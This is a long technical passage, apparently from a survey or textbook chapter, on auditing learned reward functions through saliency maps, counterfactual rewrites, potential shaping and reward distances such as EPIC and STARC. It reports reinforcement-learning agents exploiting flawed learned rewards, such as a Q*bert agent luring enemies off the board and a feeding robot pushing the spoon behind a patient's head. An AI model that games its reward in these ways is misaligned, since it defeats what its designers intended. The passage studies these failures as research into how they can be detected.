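The researchers were struck that the learned Seaquest reward still trained a better-than-random agent after the score display, its main feature, was erased. That agent's return fell by 24%, from 712 to 540. But the return of the agent trained on the true reward fell by 47%, even though erasing the score doesn't change the true reward. Something other than the learned reward must explain much of these differences, perhaps the agent's own loss of the score display or ordinary variation between runs. The published figures have no error bars, so they can't support strong conclusions.

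The Breakout results are more troubling for anyone relying on saliency maps. The map and the outputs both looked right, with or without the score, but the agent trained on the learned reward still got less than 40% of the return that training on the true reward produced. Perhaps the agent reached situations that weren't in the expert's games and the network's outputs were worse there, but Michaud and colleagues didn't investigate this.

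### Earlier maps of the same games

The 2019 maps are a check on the Breakout result because their reward was trained differently. Brown and colleagues gave their network twelve recorded games ranked from worst to best and trained it with the Bradley–Terry model to give better games a higher total reward. To make a map, they covered each 3×3-pixel patch with the background colour and added up the absolute changes in reward.

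In Breakout, most of the saliency was on the remaining bricks, with some on the ball and paddle. The network that Michaud and colleagues trained had to predict whether the player was scoring at that moment, and the ball is the best guide to that. The network trained on rankings had to estimate how well a game was going, which the number of missing bricks shows. The masking method may also matter, since blurring barely changes the middle of a solid wall of bricks. The two maps highlighted different features of the same game, and a Breakout reward could reasonably depend on either.

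Brown and colleagues took their maps as a sign that the networks were learning relevant features, but their other results make that doubtful. In Pong, the saliency was mainly on the ball and partly on the paddles, as one would hope, but the reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In the maze game Hero, the salient regions included the player's character, an explosion and a wall that the explosion had failed to destroy. The agent trained on that reward scored 0, against 13,235 for the best recorded game. In Q\*bert, Brown and colleagues found no clear meaning in the maps, and the reward predicted the true score poorly. The agent trained on it still scored 32,346, against 800 for the best recorded game, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

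So the agent failed in Hero even though the map looked sensible, and the highest score in the set came with an unreadable map. A follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), again used heat maps as supporting evidence that its learned rewards followed details connected with the true reward. Its better evidence was a comparison with agents that received +1 for every step they survived. Those agents did fairly well in several games but did not learn to play Enduro or Seaquest, while agents with the learned reward learned to play both.

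### How far the 2020 evidence goes

Michaud and colleagues describe three reward networks, one for the gridworld and one for each of the two Atari games. They read all the maps by eye and didn't measure how often a map leads to a correct conjecture or misses a fault, and three networks are too few to estimate an error rate. All three were trained by regression on correct rewards, which is the favourable case, yet two of them relied on something other than what the experimenters expected.

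The gridworld and Seaquest results show that a map can lead someone to a real fault that test data would not reveal. In both cases, changing the input proved that the fault was there. Like Atrey and colleagues, Michaud and colleagues treat maps as a source of hypotheses to test. They warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, because the methods can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to.

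They also call the maps conservative because they highlight many differences that turn out not to affect the agent. They attribute this to ordinary interpretability methods treating all changes in output as equally important. Scaling a reward up changes its outputs but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the outputs slightly and the policy substantially.

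To remove some of the irrelevant differences between rewards before plotting them, Jenner and Gleave searched among rewards that lead to the same best policy for one that is easy to read, either because most of its values are close to zero or because it changes smoothly over time. When they deliberately complicated a simple gridworld reward, the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on learned rewards, which stayed noisy in the gridworlds. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, the learned rewards became simpler, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the rewards. If so, some of the noise in a map of a learned reward comes from the reward itself, and a better display won't remove it.

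### Comparing whole trajectories

Making counterfactual inputs by hand takes time and requires a hypothesis to test. Wehner and colleagues generate them automatically. They also use short trajectories instead of single states. Changing one state can produce a situation that no sequence of actions would reach, and a single state can't show whether the reward favours a plan of several steps.

Each explanation contains two trajectories that start in the same state and then take different actions, together with the average reward of each. In the illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and a car that swerves gets +2. A user might guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. Since the two trajectories share a starting point, the difference in actions causes the difference in reward, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the difference in actions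 is responsible.

Wehner and colleagues score each candidate pair on six criteria and maximise a weighted sum:

- Validity: the two average rewards should differ a lot.
- Proximity: the trajectories should otherwise be similar.
- Diversity: the pair should differ from the pairs already shown.
- State importance: the trajectories should separate at a point where the policy strongly prefers some actions.
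- Realisticness: the alternative should score well under the learned reward, as a trained agent's behaviour would.
- Sparsity: both trajectories should be short.

They compared two ways of finding such pairs. One adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly tries random continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The other makes three deviations from the original trajectory and then lets the trained policy continue. They also generated alternatives at random as a baseline.

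The researchers used a simulated burning building with seven people to rescue. The true reward was +10 for each person saved and +1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. From 1,000 expert trajectories, they learned a reward by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and a policy against each other until the policy behaves like the expert. To test whether the explanations were informative, they trained a second network on 800 pairs to predict the learned reward of new trajectories. This network stood in for a human reader and received 46 hand-written features, such as the average distance to the nearest person.

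The tree search produced the most informative pairs, and choosing alternatives at random produced the least informative. The tree search was also the slowest method, taking about 15 seconds per pair compared with 5 for the deviation method. Among the six criteria, a high weight on validity was associated with the most informative explanations. But the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never rose above 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variance.

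Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one reward in one environment, with no human users. Their experiment also measures how well a reader could predict the learned reward, whereas an auditor needs to know whether that reward is right, and a predictable reward may still be wrong. Michaud and colleagues ran a smaller, less automated experiment, but they found a specific difference between the learned reward and the true one and showed its direction.

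### Changing one thing in a text

Researchers have since used the same kind of test on reward models for language, which score a written response to a prompt. In a gridworld, an experimenter can delete a goal and know that nothing else has changed. It's much harder to make a response more polite, for example, without also changing its length or grammar.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start with two responses that a reward model has ranked. They ask a language model to make the preferred response worse, or the other one better, along each of 15 attributes such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. Then they check whether the ranking flips. In one example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vague lowered its reward but didn't change the ranking, whereas making it encourage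 cheating flipped the ranking. Counting the flips over many pairs gives a rough measure of how sensitive the model is to each attribute.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use film reviews to show one way these rewrites can mislead. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points.

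Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. If $y$ has the attribute, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ are rewrites that remove it and add it, the estimated effect is

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

The second rewrite of that review also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was correctly zero, because both texts have their typos corrected and the correction cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that accidental changes cancel out on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. In tests of real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues also accept that an attribute's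 effect on the reward may not carry over to a language model trained on it. Michaud and colleagues ran into the same limit with their agents.

A plausible explanation of what a reward model responds to is more likely than not to fail when tested. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose reasons why a reward model preferred one response to another. An explanation passed if the reward rose when the behaviour was added to the lower-scoring response and fell when it was removed from the higher-scoring one. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explanations from smaller models that the team trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to flawed rewrites rather than wrong explanations.

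The same idea can improve the training data. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's posture and its distance from everything else on the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and move the laptop instead, so the correction can only be about the laptop. In their test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid sat beside the laptop. None of their models learned that the laptop was what mattered when trained on corrections to the robot's motion. When trained on edits to the scene, one model learned a preference close to the true one, two others penalized too wide an area, and an existing method failed to connect the preference with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and haven't yet studied how other people would choose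 between moving the robot and moving the laptop.

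## Rewards with different gradients and the same best behaviour

A learned reward's gradient can differ from the true reward's gradient even when the same behaviour is best under both. The 2020 gridworld network, for instance, gave the wrong outputs in the two-goal version but still trained good agents. Michaud and colleagues relate this to an older result about which changes to a reward don't change the best policy. This matters for sign checks because some of these changes reverse the sign of a derivative.

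### Scale, constants and potential shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies the return of every trajectory by $\lambda$, so the best policy stays the best. It also multiplies every derivative by $\lambda$, which changes the derivatives' sizes but not their signs. This is one reason to compare signs rather than sizes.

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change its gradients. It also doesn't change the best policy if every episode has the same length, or if episodes run forever with discounting. But if the agent can end an episode early, it can. Suppose a robot's reward at each step is minus its distance to a target, and the episode ends when it arrives. Adding 5 to the reward at each step makes hovering near the target better than reaching it, and no gradient map could reveal this.

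*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_{s'}R' = \nabla_{s'}R + \gamma\nabla\Phi(s'), \qquad \nabla_{s}R' = \nabla_{s}R - \nabla\Phi(s), \qquad \nabla_{a}R' = \nabla_{a}R.$$

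Since $\Phi$ can be nearly any function, the extra terms can outweigh the original gradient and flip its sign.

The best policy survives because each state's potential enters the total when the agent arrives and leaves it when the agent departs. Over $T$ steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

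The policy does not affect the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ shifts the return of every policy equally. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends. The other term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, vanishes in an endless episode if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. In an episode that ends, $\Phi$ must be zero at the terminal states.

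Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping is safe in this way and that no other added term is safe in every environment. They also traced some well-known bugs in hand-written rewards to bonuses that don't have this form. A bonus for every step towards a goal, with no penalty for steps away from it, rewards an agent for pacing back and forth. If the bonus is a difference in potential and $\gamma = 1$, the step back loses exactly the reward that the step forward gained. Jenner and colleagues later showed that shaping is still the only safe addition when some transitions are known to be impossible, provided the agent can control which of the possible next states it reaches.

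### A target on a line

An agent moves along a line towards a target at 0. Its true reward for moving from position $x$ to position $x'$ is $-|x'|$, without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the episode ends when it reaches the target. The derivative of the true reward with respect to $x'$ changes sign at the target, because increasing $x'$ raises the reward on the left of the target and lowers it on the right.

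Now shape this reward with the potential $\Phi(x) = kx$, where $k$ is greater than 1:

$$R' = -|x'| + kx' - kx.$$

| Derivative | True reward | Shaped reward | Shaped reward with $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $x'$, right of the target | −1 | $k-1$ | +1 |
| In $x'$, left of the target | +1 | $k+1$ | +3 |
| In $x$ | 0 | $-k$ | −2 |

The $x'$ derivative no longer changes sign, so on a map of it this reward appears to favour moving right everywhere. A sign check would fail the reward at every state to the right of the target.

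But the best policy is the same. Take $k = 2$ and an agent that starts at 3 and moves one unit per step. Going straight to the target earns $-2$, $-1$ and $0$ under the true reward, for a total of $-3$. Under the shaped reward it earns $-4$, $-3$ and $-2$, for a total of $-9$. If the agent first steps right to 4 and then turns round, the total is $-10$ under the true reward and $-16$ under the shaped reward. The detour therefore lowers the total by 7 under both rewards. Under the shaped reward, however, the first step earns $-2$ if it goes right and $-4$ if it goes left, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would go the wrong way.

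The shaping would change the best policy if episodes instead ran for a fixed number of steps. An agent standing on the target before the last step could then move to 1 and earn $-1 + 2 = +1$, while staying put would earn 0.

Adding the derivatives in $x$ and $x'$ is an easy fix in this example. The $k$ and $-k$ cancel, leaving $-1$ on the right and $+1$ on the left, as in the true reward. The sum measures how the reward changes when the start and end of the transition shift sideways by the same amount.

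This works only because the potential is a straight line. In general, the sum still contains $\Phi'(x') - \Phi'(x)$, which is roughly the curvature of the potential times the length of the step. Take $\Phi(x) = 2x^2$, whose slope is $4x$, and a step from 0.5 to 1. The derivative in $x'$ is $-1 + 4 = 3$ and the derivative in $x$ is $-2$, so their sum is $+1$, but the true value is $-1$. The sum would have the right sign if the step were shorter than 0.25. Discounting also leaves a remainder, even for a straight line, but it's only $-(1-\gamma)k$.

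A saliency map can also mislead when its signs are correct. The reward $|x| - |x'|$ is positive when the agent moves closer to the target, and its derivative with respect to $x'$ matches that of the true reward everywhere. But this reward is pure shaping, with potential $-|x|$. Every path from 3 to the target earns a total of 3, however long it takes, so the agent has no reason to get there quickly.

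### Rewards that take only the state and action

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a reward of the form $R(s,a)$ can contain any potential shaping if the environment is deterministic. Shaping involves the next state, which in such an environment is determined by the state and action.

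On the line, let the action be the size of the move, so $x' = x + a$. The shaped reward becomes $-|x+a| + ka$. Its derivative in $x$ has the right sign on both sides of the target, because changing $x$ with $a$ fixed moves $x$ and $x'$ by the same amount and leaves $ka$ unchanged. The derivative in $a$ is $k - 1$ or $k + 1$, and the $k$ looks like a constant bonus for moving right. With a curved potential, the derivative in $x$ is misleading too.

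When an action can lead randomly to several next states, $R(s,a)$ can't reproduce the shaping from most potentials. It can still do so for constant potentials, but these have no gradient. A reward that takes only the state is even more limited, because it can't reproduce the shaping from a potential that differs between the next states an agent can choose from. A wrong sign in the gradient of such a reward is therefore harder to explain as shaping.

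Rewards that take the next state as input are ambiguous in a different way when transitions are random. Suppose an action moves the agent to position 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its expected reward under $-|x'|$ is $-1.5$. A learned reward of $-2$ at position 1 and $-1$ at position 2 has the same expectation, even though it increases with distance from the target. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change $S'$-redistribution.

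Redistribution is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, whereas shaping is harmless in every environment. If the probabilities changed so that the agent nearly always landed at 2, the learned reward would overrate the action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, a previously harmless redistribution can be chosen to give any desired expected reward in the new environment. A wrong sign caused by redistribution is therefore a good reason not to reuse the reward in a different environment, even if the agent trained on it does well in the current one.

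### What different kinds of data leave undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much each kind of training data leaves undetermined about the reward function. They assumed unlimited data, a finite number of states and people whose choices exactly match the learning algorithm's model of them, so real data can only leave more undetermined.

| Training data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
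|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry choices between clips of any length and starting point | Any change on impossible transitions |
| Bradley–Terry choices between whole trajectories from a starting state | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; any change on unreachable transitions |
| Error-free choices between clips | Positive scaling and, in some environments, any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero; any change on impossible transitions |
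| The full set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

Even the first row, the most favourable, doesn't determine the gradient. In a deterministic environment, a given state and action have only one possible next state. The derivative of $R(s,a,s')$ with respect to $s'$ measures how the reward changes when the next state changes but the state and action don't. Such a transition is impossible, so even perfect preference data don't constrain this derivative. The data do constrain how the reward changes when a change in the action also changes the next state, so that combined derivative is safer to check.

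The strong result in the first row also relies on comparing single transitions with empty clips, which nobody does in practice. Those comparisons would let the data determine the zero point of the reward, which comparisons between clips of equal length cannot do. The result also relies on people making errors. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, how often someone picks the worse clip shows how much worse it is, so the choices of someone who never errs would show only how the clips rank.

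That loss can be serious even though an increasing transformation preserves the sign of every derivative wherever the transformation's slope is positive. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, a gamble earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, and the episode then ends. The gamble is better because its expected reward is 1.5. If the learned reward turns the 3 into 1.5, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the gamble is now worth 0.75, so the agent chooses the safe action. Checking the signs of the gradients would not reveal this error.

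Demonstrations are the weakest source in the table. One can build an alternative reward that fits the optimal policies by assigning any value to each state, setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve that value exactly, and letting every other action fall short by any amount. The shortfall and its derivatives can vary from state to state in any pattern.

### The prompt term in language reward models

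A language reward model computes a number $r(x,y)$ from a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry probability depends on $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Now add any function of the prompt alone:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

The $c(x)$ cancels from the difference. Every predicted probability stays the same, and so do the training loss and the test accuracy. The gradient on the response doesn't change either, but the gradient on the prompt changes by $\nabla c(x)$. (For text, the gradient is taken with respect to the vectors that represent the words.)

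Suppose $u$ measures how polite the prompt is, and two reward models are identical except that one has an extra term, $-5u$. The term lowers the scores of all responses to a polite prompt equally. A language model trained on either reward chooses only the response, so the term doesn't change which response is best. But a saliency map of the reward model with the extra term shows a strong negative gradient on "please" and "thank you", which someone might misread as a penalty for polite users. The term does matter if someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the responses that score above some threshold.

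The part of the prompt gradient that preferences do determine is the difference

$$\nabla_x\left[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right].$$

If politeness in the prompt makes the model favour long responses, this difference shows that effect without $c(x)$. A map of a single response's score mixes the effect with the gradient of $c(x)$, which the training data never constrained.

Classifiers have the same problem in a worse form. A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

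$$p_i = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry formula is a softmax over two options. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit of a softmax. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. In a classifier, $g$ can depend on the whole image, so the entire saliency map is arbitrary, whereas in a reward model the added function can depend only on the prompt.

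Srinivas and Fleuret argue that logit maps of ordinary classifiers still look sensible because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradient reflects this model. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training term that improved the implied image model, one had a term that made it worse, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked as least important and measured how well the network still classified the images. The networks with the improved image model and with the gradient penalty did best, and the one with the worsened image model did worst.

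Those two networks might simply have been more robust to missing pixels. So Srinivas and Fleuret also used each map to choose which pixels to remove from the inputs of one ordinary network. The maps from the same two networks identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own map did. This makes it harder to treat a network's gradient map as a description of that network. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation or, failing that, recommend using them only on networks trained in one of these two ways.

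They give another example that applies directly to rewards fitted by regression. Adding a small, rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to a function barely changes its values but can greatly change its slope. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the output changes by at most 0.001, while the derivative swings between $-10$ and $+10$ around its original value. A very small test error therefore does not limit the gradient error unless the network is also smooth.

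### Removing scale and shaping with EPIC

When the true reward is known, one can remove the harmless differences before comparing. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with the EPIC distance, whose name stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. They begin by converting each reward to a standard form. Write $m(s)$ for the average reward for leaving state $s$ when the action and the next state come at random, independently of each other, from chosen distributions, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over random states. The standard form is then

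$$C(R) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\bar m.$$

If $R$ contains $-\Phi(s)$, then $-m(s)$ contains $+\Phi(s)$ and cancels it. Similarly, $\gamma m(s')$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the last term removes what is left. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard form.

The next step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is a pseudometric rather than a metric, because different rewards can be at distance zero.

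One of Gleave and colleagues' test cases closely resembles the example on the line. An agent gets a reward of 1 near the origin, and a shaped version of this reward adds $|x'| - |x|$. Away from the origin, the shaped version's derivative in $x'$ points away from the target on both sides. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was less than 0.001. Correlating total episode rewards gave a distance of 0.56, because the episodes started in different places, so the $\Phi(s_0)$ term varied between them.

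They also learned rewards for a task where a point must go round a wall to reach a goal, then trained agents on each reward. A second maze had the wall in a different position. They designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random movements | EPIC distance, random and expert movements | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
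|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance trained good agents in both mazes. Mirage had the smallest distance of all under random movements, because those movements rarely reach the remote spot, but it trained one of the worst agents. Gradient maps have the same weakness because they also describe only the states that someone chose to look at.

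EPIC yields a single number, which doesn't show what went wrong. But the standard form is a function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so the sign check can be run on its gradient. On the line with $\gamma = 1$, the true reward and every shaped version of it have the standard form $-|x'|$ plus a constant. The gradient of the standard form therefore shows the sign reversal even when the potential is curved, where adding the two derivatives failed. For other true rewards, the standard form may have a different gradient from the original, so the check has to compare the standard forms of the learned and true rewards.

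EPIC's averages require outputs for randomly paired states, and many of those pairs are transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the outputs may be inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance called DARD that averages only over next states the environment can produce, so it needs a model of the environment.

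*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes $S'$-redistribution as well as scale and shaping. In a given environment, those three changes are exactly the ones that preserve the ranking of all policies, so a STARC distance is zero only when two rewards rank every policy identically. A small STARC distance also guarantees that optimising one reward loses little return under the other, relative to the range of returns available. EPIC has no guarantee of that form. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

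Estimating these distances is harder in continuous tasks. In Reacher, the STARC estimate was about 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, though the real distance is 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was as expected, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would probably conclude that the reward was wrong.

### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

Jenner and Gleave only look for an equivalent reward that is easier to read, so they don't need the true reward. They represent $\Phi$ as a table or a small neural network, add the shaping term to the learned reward, and adjust $\Phi$ by gradient descent to minimise an objective such as the average absolute reward or the average absolute difference between consecutive rewards. They also tried logarithmic versions of both. The learned reward can be any function, since the procedure only needs its outputs.

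Learned rewards probably contain shaping, because people tend to reward progress even when the task only counts the final result. Jenner and Gleave imitated this in their task with the car in a valley by adding shaping to the true reward before using it to generate preferences. The reward learned from these preferences was complicated, and their method produced a simplified version that was much easier to read. When they shaped the true reward directly with a linear potential, the method recovered the original up to a constant. With a more complex potential, it got closer to the original but did not fully recover it.

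In the gridworlds, rewards learned from preferences stayed noisy, but the goal became somewhat easier to see. Rewards that the adversarial method learned from demonstrations were further from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

Jenner and Gleave mention two limits. First, shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so a real training algorithm may produce different policies from the original reward and the simplified one a person inspects, even though the two are equivalent in theory. Second, shaping covers only changes that preserve the best behaviour in every environment, so a simplified reward may keep complications that don't matter in the one environment it is meant for.

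They apply their cost functions to the reward's values, but suggest that saliency maps might benefit from making the *gradient* sparse instead. On the line, for example, we can choose $k$ in the reward $-|x'| + kx' - kx$ to minimise the sum of the absolute derivatives in $x$ and $x'$, averaged over transitions. If a share $p$ of the transitions end to the right of the target, this average is $1 + 2k(1-p)$ for $k$ between 0 and 1. When $p$ is less than 1, it is smallest at $k = 0$, which recovers the true reward and its sign reversal. But if every transition in the data ends to the right, $p$ is 1 and all these values of $k$ tie. At $k = 1$, the reward on those transitions is $-x$, whose derivative in $x'$ is zero.

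## Wrong signs in robot rewards learned from preferences, 2022–2023

If every training example approaches a target from the same side, the data don't determine how the reward should change on the other side. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this fault in a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, where the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. Their paper, first titled *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

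### Three tasks with known rewards

The main tasks were Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries a spoon of food to a patient's mouth. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, the size of the action, where the food ends up and how hard the robot presses on the patient. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm has to scratch a spot on the patient's arm repeatedly without using too much force.

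The reward networks received the state and the action, a total of 13 inputs in Reacher, 40 in Feeding and 42 in Itch Scratching. Tien and colleagues added features where necessary so that the true reward could be computed from the inputs. More than half of the inputs in each task were distractors, such as the joint angles.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps to produce trajectories of widely varying quality. They used the true reward, rather than human judgements, to label the better trajectory in each pair. Taking every pair from 40, 120 or 324 trajectories produced datasets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only about eight times as many trajectories.

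They fitted a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. Then they trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. To tell a bad reward from a failure of reinforcement learning, they also trained a policy on the true reward and scored both policies with both rewards. If the policy trained on the learned reward performs badly but still scores higher on that reward than the other policy does, the problem is the learned reward rather than reinforcement learning.

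### High accuracy and failed policies

These are the results with the largest dataset, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
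| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

Under each of the three learned rewards, the policy trained on that reward scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. The Feeding robot moved the spoon into the patient's head and behind it. The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while keeping the tip near the itch.

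The networks ranked ordinary failures correctly, placing a folded arm below a successful reach in Reacher and spilled food below a successful feed in Feeding. But the training data didn't include an arm that was both folded and spinning very fast, and the Reacher network gave that state a very high reward.

More comparisons helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with the smallest dataset to 43.7% and then 60.3% with larger ones. In Reacher, they raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, the reward learned from the largest dataset was 94.3% accurate, but its policy had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward.

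HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, shows why it's worth scoring both policies with both rewards. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in only 33.0% of trials, against 86.0% for the policy trained on the true reward. However, the better policy also scored higher under the learned reward, at 816.0 against 190.6. Tien and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to reinforcement learning rather than to the learned reward. The HalfCheetah reward was clearly misidentified only with the smallest dataset.

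### Signed maps of the failures

Michaud and colleagues had shown only the size of the gradient in their gridworld. Tien and colleagues plotted the signed gradient at every time step of one trajectory from the policy trained on the learned reward. Next to each map, they plotted how much each feature varied over the trajectory, including its range.

In Feeding, the important feature was `diff_y`, the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's along one axis. Its gradient was positive and nearly constant throughout the trajectory. A correct reward's gradient would turn negative as soon as the robot went behind the head, because the spoon would then be moving away from the mouth. In the training data, every successful feed took place in front of the face. The signed difference and the actual distance agreed there, so the network could rank the pairs correctly using the signed difference.

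The most important of three suspicious features in the Reacher map was a small positive slope on the speeds of the two joints. Joint speed doesn't appear in the true reward, but the training data contained slightly more states with both high speed and high reward than expected by chance, and the network learned this correlation. Someone looking only at the gradients could easily have dismissed the slope as noise, but the range plot showed that the speeds varied enormously, because nothing in the learned reward stopped the arm from spinning faster.

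The small slope on speed could therefore affect the reward more than steeper slopes on features that varied less. A plot of feature ranges can only show this if it uses data from a trained policy, because the range in the training data may be much smaller.

The other two features were `diff_y`, which had a positive slope in Reacher as well, and the torque on one joint. The true reward penalises all torque, but the learned reward penalised the first torque and rewarded the second at nearly every time step.

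In Itch Scratching, the map showed large positive gradients on two components of the distance to the itch and on the commands to the last two joints. If the reward always rises with a joint command, the robot gets more reward by continuing to turn that joint in the same direction, which fits the circling motion. The gradients also stayed roughly constant over time, but the effect of each input should change with the situation, because a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and isn't pressing too hard.

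### Removing and hiding inputs

To test whether distractors caused the failures, Tien and colleagues removed them from the network's inputs and trained new rewards. In Reacher, removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy. When they removed only some, performance fell almost in proportion to the number left. This supports the explanation based on joint speed, though the joint angles and the target's coordinates were also among the distractors. Accuracy also improved slightly, so the training data contained some evidence against the distractors.

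Removing the irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding. Tien and colleagues explain that the main fault there involves `diff_y`, an input the true reward does depend on. Removing other inputs can't correct the wrong sign on `diff_y`.

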